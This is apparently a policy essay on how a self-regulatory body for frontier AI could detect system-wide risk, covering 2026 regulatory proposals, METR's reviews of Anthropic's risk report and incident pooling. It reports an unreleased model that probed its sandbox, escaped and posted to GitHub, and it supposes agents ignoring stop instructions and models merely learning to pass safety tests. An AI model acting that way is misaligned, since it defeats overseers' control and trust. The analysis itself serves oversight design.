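The developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and gain nothing, although each would gain $0.5 billion if both ran them. The rest of the world loses much more, since each set of tests would have been worth $10 billion to everyone together.

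Anthropic's record illustrates how hard it is to tell whether competition is affecting a company's behaviour. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. Calvin says that the latest version of Anthropic's main safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. He also says that a second, weaker framework has no binding rules about how Anthropic uses models internally.

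Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, in what he calls a "race to the top", but has much more influence if its models are among the best. He pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made for the sake of caution, including strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training after a series of safety incidents. So competition has not always prevailed over caution, and one company's change of policy is weak evidence of a race.

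Comparing several companies over time would reveal more. A supervisor would need to know how long each developer tested each model, what it left out, when it changed its safety rules, and when it learned of a rival's planned release. If all of them cut testing from twelve weeks to six in the same year, an examiner who compared each with its peers would find nothing unusual. An examiner who enforced a fixed twelve-week minimum at every developer would prevent this decline, even without data on competition between them. Checks on individual firms can therefore solve a shared problem, as long as the standard doesn't change with common practice.

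### Where the comparison with finance fails

The case for watching the whole system rests partly on the idea that a single bank's failure usually does little lasting harm, which may not be true of a single AI model's failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its own models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, by automating AI research, or by helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Such a catastrophe could happen even if other companies' models were safe.

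This can reverse the lesson of the two banks. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. If the developers are so alike that they always fail together, the chance is 1 percent. So when one failure is enough to do most of the damage, similarity between firms makes that damage less likely.

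Making each developer safer is the most effective measure in this example. Halving each one's risk to 0.5 percent cuts the figure for independent failures to about 2.5 percent, and an examiner who visits one developer at a time can help achieve this. The 2008 crisis is therefore not a reason to treat firm-by-firm testing as secondary in AI. Similarity between models would still be dangerous wherever people rely on one developer's model to catch or contain another's.

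Frontier AI also has very few firms, whereas FINRA alone oversees thousands of brokers. METR, a small non-profit, has already assessed four of the most important AI developers together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. One body could therefore plausibly see most of the frontier, which no securities SRO could do in finance.

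A model-by-model examiner would see much less of what happens after a model is released. Kim and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with more than 2,000 models, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without telling its developer. Cash-managing agents, booking platforms and cloud contracts belong to the developers' customers and suppliers. A body with authority only over developers would have a gap like that of FINRA, whose authority stopped at the broker.

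AI also has no agreed equivalent of capital or losses. Supervisors can compare brokers' net capital across firms and add it up. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish safety test results, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Anthropic's report shows what developers offer instead. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, consists of eight main claims and many smaller ones. The report describes one danger as "very unlikely", another as "somewhat unlikely" and the expected harm from a third as "low". These judgements may be honest and careful, but a supervisor can't add Anthropic's "low" to Google's, or tell whether the two companies mean the same thing by it.

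Numerical requirements in finance did not guarantee safety either, since Bear Stearns met its capital requirement throughout its last week. But an agreed number gives outsiders something definite to dispute. Without one, a supervisor must rely much more on the evidence behind each company's judgement.

### How well can outsiders judge one company?

METR's work with Anthropic shows how difficult this is even at a single company. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their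 conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

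METR had much better access for two further studies, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The better access did not settle the question, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

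Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders can read METR's conclusions and can't check most of the reasons for them.

Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies with government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but Gyges is right that METR depends on Anthropic for its authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss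 its government supervisors.

The secrecy that protects each company also makes it harder to find weaknesses that several companies share. Cotra observes that developers learn about one another's safety work mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. If OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap as Anthropic's, neither company could easily discover this from what the other publishes, but an evaluator with access to both companies could.

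## What would an AI self-regulator need in order to see system-wide risk?

An evaluator with access to several developers could find shared weaknesses, but only by comparing the developers. Most of the 2026 proposals for an AI self-regulator would have it judge one model or one company at a time.

### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an SRO for frontier AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He worried mainly that competition discourages caution, while rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Under his proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that includes every major developer except xAI, would become the SRO. Congress would make membership compulsory for the largest developers, perhaps a dozen companies. If a model scored above a set threshold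 on a test of biological danger, for example, its developer would have to run more tests before releasing it. The SRO could fine a developer that skipped them and suspend the model.

Thomas's second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June. Google's framework adopted the FINRA model, while OpenAI wanted a stronger public evaluator. OpenAI's plan would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, into the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI would also measure how far AI was improving itself.

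The FINRA model gained much more attention on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in favour of it. He proposed a standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Companies would volunteer their models at first, and once the tests were shown to work, passing them could become a condition of release in the United States. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, writes that companies would submit models at least 30 days before release, but Nguyen and colleagues write "up to thirty days". The second wording would allow a company to submit a model two days before release, when an evaluator could do little with it.

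Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Under the plan, the SEC would supervise the new regulator. But by late September, a draft executive order for a body with federal oversight had failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

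Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided to go ahead with a standards body without the government. They had begun discussing it before mid-September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. A later report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, said they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan, the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce them.

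On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it as an "Accord on Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls on their models' abilities and behaviour, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

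By early December none of these plans had produced a regulator with legal power over AI developers.

### What the proposed bodies would look for

| Proposal | Mandate | Reach | Data | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Catastrophic risks from frontier models, and competition that weakens safety | Large developers, including models they use only internally | Audits and tests of each developer | Binding rules, fines, suspensions |
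| Google and Hassabis | Dangerous abilities of each frontier model | Volunteers at first, later any frontier model released in the US | Its own tests of each model | None at first, later a say over release |
| Plan linked to Bessent | Not reported | Frontier developers, under the SEC | Not reported | Not reported |
| Standards Authority | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Companies that join | Possibly incident reports | Not set out |
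| White House accord | Each company's own controls | Six signatories | Outside audits, and reports to each company's board | None |

Thomas's plan is the only one in the table that clearly targets a danger arising between companies. A compulsory minimum standard would stop developers from undercutting one another on safety, much as a fixed twelve-week testing period would. But it would not reveal whether several companies' models make the same mistakes, or whether their customers all depend on one cloud provider.

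FINRA has no duty to look for dangers to the financial system, so Thomas is right only in a loose sense to list systemic risk among the subjects of its rules. An AI regulator modelled on FINRA's statute would also have no duty to look for system-wide risk.

The committee of safety officers in Thomas's July design would help more. Each developer would name one officer, and the committee would have direct access to the SRO's board. Thomas borrowed the idea from a similar committee of industry experts at NERC, the grid's reliability body. Safety officers from six companies might notice that they had all seen the same strange behaviour. But they would still work for competing companies and owe their employers secrecy, and Thomas does not make comparing companies one of the committee's regular tasks.

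The White House accord is further from system-level supervision, because each company checks its own models and reports to its own board. All six companies could keep their promises while their shared risks grew. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, draws on finance to warn technology companies that good risk management at each firm may still miss risks to the system.

### Would an SRO do this better than a government agency?

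Thomas gives four main reasons to prefer an SRO: it can change its rules quickly, draw on the developers' expertise, pay high salaries and keep some distance from politics.

FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas says larger changes often take a few months. But more than four years passed between FINRA's first draft of its liquidity schedule and the first reports, and NERC took almost twelve years to turn its advice on cold weather into a binding rule. An SRO therefore seems to act fast on technical details and slowly on anything its members find costly, which would include collecting data from all of them on their suppliers and failures.

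The argument about pay is stronger. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He concedes that Congress could in theory free an agency from the usual limits on pay and procedure, but says it has never given a direct regulator all the advantages of an SRO. Britain's experience suggests that a public body can still do useful work. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of testing frontier models for the British government. Hiring engineers does not give either an SRO or a public agency all the expertise it needs, because much of what matters for system-wide risk is known only to the banks, hospitals and cloud companies that use or supply AI.

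The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* made political independence a stronger argument for an SRO. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the SRO's board for independence. Its members would serve terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. CAISI's troubles support his argument. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. Detecting slow changes across an industry takes years of consistent records, which are hard to keep in an office that loses its leaders so often.

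Thomas's plan would protect the board from the president, but the industry could still influence who joins it. Although independent governors would outnumber industry governors, each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. If there were ten industry governors, as on FINRA's board, any five could block a candidate. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. That is sensible for settling disputes, but it is a weakness for detecting shared risks, because the companies could keep out anyone who seemed likely to ask questions that could cost them money.

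Critics of Hassabis's plan have mostly worried that it would be too lenient. FINRA has the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but Kahn cites a finding by SLCG Economic Consulting that it labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making testing compulsory.

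Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has the opposite fear, that the rules would be strict in ways that suit the largest companies. He accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. Thomas replies to this general worry that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the added cost of safety rules would not keep many competitors out. His reply is more convincing for his own plan, which would require public comment and government approval for major rules, than for the Standards Authority, which three of the largest developers are designing by themselves.

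Some proposals would give the government a larger role. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with Thomas about the problem of speed, and describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for laws to require outside testing, place evaluators inside developers and let the government block risky training.

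The government can already stop a model. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, and later lifted them after informal negotiations. Other developers had no published rule showing what would lead to the same treatment. An SRO could supply the technical findings for such decisions and leave the decision itself to the government, as happened at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

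Constitutional law supports the same conclusion. As the Cato Institute explained in August 2026, Congress generally can't give private parties coercive power without oversight, but private bodies may help to regulate if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion from an AI regulator could likewise keep a company's models off the market. Government review reduces the legal problem, but it brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. These would hinder detection less than punishment. An SRO could publish non-binding warnings with few constitutional problems, though forcing companies to hand over records would raise more. Congress could let the SRO study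 the whole field freely and have the supervising agency back any demand for data that a company resisted.

The Cato article proposes several small regulators instead of a single powerful one. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Evaluators would compete within each field, and CAISI would set common minimum standards. Competition has an advantage here, because many authorities shared the same mistaken belief before 2008. If three evaluators each have a 30 percent chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If they use the same methods and make the same errors, the chance stays at 30 percent.

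Dividing the work by field can leave some risks unsupervised, though. If many companies' AI agents all move cash at once, that is neither a biological nor a cyber risk, so each body could reasonably leave it to another. Britain's divided supervision had the same problem before 2008. CAISI would have to look for dangers that none of the fields covers, and the Cato article does not propose that role for it.

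### A written duty to assess the whole field

The law that creates an AI self-regulator should require it to publish a yearly assessment of risks across all frontier developers. NERC has such a duty for the power grid. The securities SROs had no such duty and looked into auction-rate securities only after customers complained.

The assessment should answer the same questions each year: how often different developers' models give the same wrong answer, which suppliers most of the developers' large customers share, and how long each developer tested its latest model compared with a year earlier. An SRO free to choose its questions could drop one when the answer became embarrassing.

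The statute must also list this duty among the SRO's purposes. Thomas would let the supervising agency change the SRO's rules only on subjects within that list, to keep politicians from taking over its work. If the list named only biological, cyber and autonomy risks, the agency might lack the power to order a rule about shared suppliers. A general phrase such as "the public interest" would be a weak substitute, as FINRA's statute shows.

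Twenty engineers working full time on the assessment would cost about $20 million a year at Thomas's benchmark, excluding computing. That is affordable, but those engineers would be unavailable to test new models, and testing may matter more when a single model could cause a catastrophe. The assessment could also be wrong, as the IMF's were before 2008. A requirement to publish the assessment's main assumptions and any staff dissent, such as Rajan's at the IMF, would give outsiders something to challenge, though it would not prevent errors.

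### Pooled incidents and test results

Suppose that in an ordinary year each of six developers has a 20 percent chance of seeing an agent ignore an instruction to stop. A developer that sees this once may put it down to bad luck. But if the incidents were unrelated, the chance of all six developers seeing one in the same year would be 0.2^6, or about one in 16,000. If that happens, a common cause is much more likely, perhaps a flaw in software they all use, but none of the six can tell this from its own records.

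The Standards Authority's plan for incident reporting is therefore one of its most promising features. Developers would need common definitions to make their reports comparable, and they would have to report near misses as well as accidents. They would also have to name the software, cloud company and customers involved. FINRA's liquidity schedule usually omits such names, which makes it hard to see when firms depend on the same company.

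The SRO should also keep each model's answer to each test question, because total scores don't show whether models make the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through the engineering body MLCommons, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. They also doubt that a single test can certify a model that keeps changing, and would rather certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously. Continuous monitoring would also let a system-level supervisor see whether several companies' models are changing in the same way.

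Pooling information across companies creates a serious security risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A system-level supervisor would need a fourth level for patterns across companies, which SRO staff could study but competitors couldn't see.

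That conflicts with Thomas's idea of borrowing staff from member companies to help draft rules. An engineer on loan from Google should not read Anthropic's incident reports. The SRO could limit borrowed staff to drafting and let only its permanent employees handle the pooled data. It would then lose some of the expertise that is a main argument for having an SRO, so the salaries it offers permanent employees would matter even more.

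Antitrust law is another obstacle. Thomas's statute would exempt cooperation on safety, but the Standards Authority would start without a statute, so lawyers might limit what its members share. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect such agreements from antitrust claims.

### Reach over internal use, open models and customers

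A regulator that sees a model only 30 days before release will miss anything that happens earlier. The British AI Security Institute says risks now emerge during development. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model whose instructions included posting a result on GitHub, although it was running in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then escaped through them and posted the result. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. A regulator with no access to internal models would have learned of the episode only if OpenAI told it. Thomas's plan covers internal models, and Nguyen and colleagues would also guarantee evaluators access to them.

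The membership threshold can also exclude companies whose models are widely used. Thomas would begin with companies that maintain a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations, or basic calculations. A company with five models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations each would fall outside, even though it had used 4.5 × 10²⁶ in total and thousands of businesses might run its models. Thomas admits that computing is an imprecise measure of what a model can do, and he would let the supervising agency add companies that structure themselves to evade the rules. To detect shared weaknesses, the SRO also needs to know about models that are widely used but not especially powerful.

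Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need different rules because their developers may be abroad or have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would let American businesses use only open models on an approved list. The government would pay to test the models, and each business would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. For foreign models that stay on their developer's computers, cloud companies could offer only versions that the SRO had certified. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would evade these rules but expects them to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume. Kahn raises the harder case of a foreign government that builds a dangerous model for its own army and never needs American approval.

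Customers are even harder to cover. An SRO could not sensibly regulate every company that uses an AI agent, and small firms would resent the paperwork. But it doesn't need that much authority to detect shared dependence. Existing regulators could ask the largest banks, hospitals and utilities which models and suppliers they rely on, and pass the answers to the SRO in a common format. This is cheaper than bringing customers into the SRO, but it depends on the cooperation of agencies that may have other priorities.

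### Money the companies can't withdraw and evaluators they don't choose

Thomas would fund the SRO through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten the budget by withholding its fees. The supervising agency would approve the budget, and the statute would set minimum and maximum rates for the charge as a percentage of spending on computing.

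Suppose companies spend $400 billion a year on computing for AI and the SRO collects 0.1 percent of that, or $400 million. Half of this income would pay 200 engineers. If spending halves in a slump, the SRO's income falls to $200 million, which would pay only the engineers. It could ask to raise the rate, but the industry would be least willing to pay more then. A slump may also be when developers are most tempted to cut their own safety work, so the SRO should save part of its income in good years.

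The charge would not remove all of the industry's influence either, since a company such as Google both sells computing power and develops models. Nguyen and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of work. Neutral sources, excluding AI companies, would pay for the standards that define what counts as safe. Industry would pay for the shared testing equipment. Outside institutions with a record of serving the public would evaluate the models, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy and Technology for civil rights. Each developer's agreement would tie its funding to access for several years, so it could not quietly withdraw either one.

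This separation is better than a public majority on the board because it limits what industry money can affect. But neutral funding depends on sources such as Congress and charitable donors, which can lose interest. Separation also makes it easier for each body to do its own job well but overlook the system as a whole. Someone would need to be clearly responsible for the yearly assessment and have access to the results of all three bodies.

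Developers should not choose their own auditors. The Standards Authority would certify outside auditors, and if each developer could then pick one, auditors would have a reason to become known as easy to work with. The Gujarat trial and the record of issuer-pays credit ratings both suggest that the SRO should assign auditors and pay them itself. Rotating auditors among developers would also help, because an auditor who had seen three companies would be more likely to recognise a fault they shared. But each new auditor must spend weeks learning how a company works, and few people are qualified to do this.

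### A public body that watches both the system and the SRO

An SRO can see only part of the system, so a public body should watch the rest and check the SRO's work. That body would need authority to collect data from cloud companies, chip makers and large users of AI, and staff who could repeat some of the SRO's tests, as the second group of engineers did in Gujarat.

Thomas thinks CAISI is the best starting point. He argues that the SEC knows how to supervise SROs but lacks the technical skill and security clearances to judge cyber and biological tests. He would turn the parts of CAISI that evaluate models and coordinate with other agencies into a separate supervising agency within the Commerce Department. The new agency could also enforce the SRO's rules if the SRO failed to. This would give developers a capable supervisor, but most of the duties Thomas lists for it concern the SRO itself,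 so Congress would have to add a duty to watch the wider system.

Financial links between AI companies, such as a chip maker's stake in a developer that buys its chips, are a good example of what an SRO would miss. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes a new public regulator for the AI industry and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. Both proposals go far beyond detection. Someone who doubts that such a separation is wise can still accept that somebody should know who owes what to whom.

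Two bodies can also leave gaps between them. The statute should assign each part of the yearly assessment to one of them and require the public body to report on any part the SRO leaves out. The public body would remain exposed to political pressure, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council has been, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* no legal form can fully protect it. That is a reason to keep the SRO's assessment separate and publish it even if the government disagrees.

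### A duty to answer warnings

Many of the failures in finance and on the grid came after somebody had seen the danger, and AI already has a case that looks similar. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the incident.

Thomas proposes that an agency supervising an AI SRO be able to set a deadline for a new rule and write its own if the SRO fails to respond adequately. This would combine FERC's power over NERC with the SEC's power to rewrite rules. By his account, FERC can order NERC to write a standard but can't impose consequences if the result is inadequate. In August 2011, FERC and NERC staff reported on the frozen power plants in Texas. If FERC had then used the power Thomas proposes and given NERC 18 months, the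 deadline would have passed in February 2013, eight years before the storm that killed 246 people.

FERC could have ordered a cold-weather standard in 2011 but did not, so giving the supervisor a discretionary power is not enough. The deadline for responding should start automatically when the SRO or the public body issues a formal warning. The recipient, whether a developer, a cloud company or a government agency, would have to act on the warning or explain in writing why not.

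A rule like this makes false alarms more expensive. Suppose each warning costs companies $50 million to investigate and fix, and only one in ten is right. The industry then spends $500 million for each real danger it removes, which is worth it to prevent a disaster but not a few hours of lost service. The SRO might also respond to complaints about cost by issuing fewer or vaguer warnings. Requiring a board vote before a warning becomes formal would filter out the weakest ones, but it would also give the industry governors a say in which dangers everyone else hears about. Letting the public body issue formal warnings too would be safer.

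Recipients should be free to refuse to act on a warning, because some warnings will be wrong and the people closest to a system may know why. Their written reasons would still be useful. Under this rule, the SEC staff who identified Bear Stearns's mortgage risks in 2006 would have had to put their warning in writing, and the firm would have had to reply.
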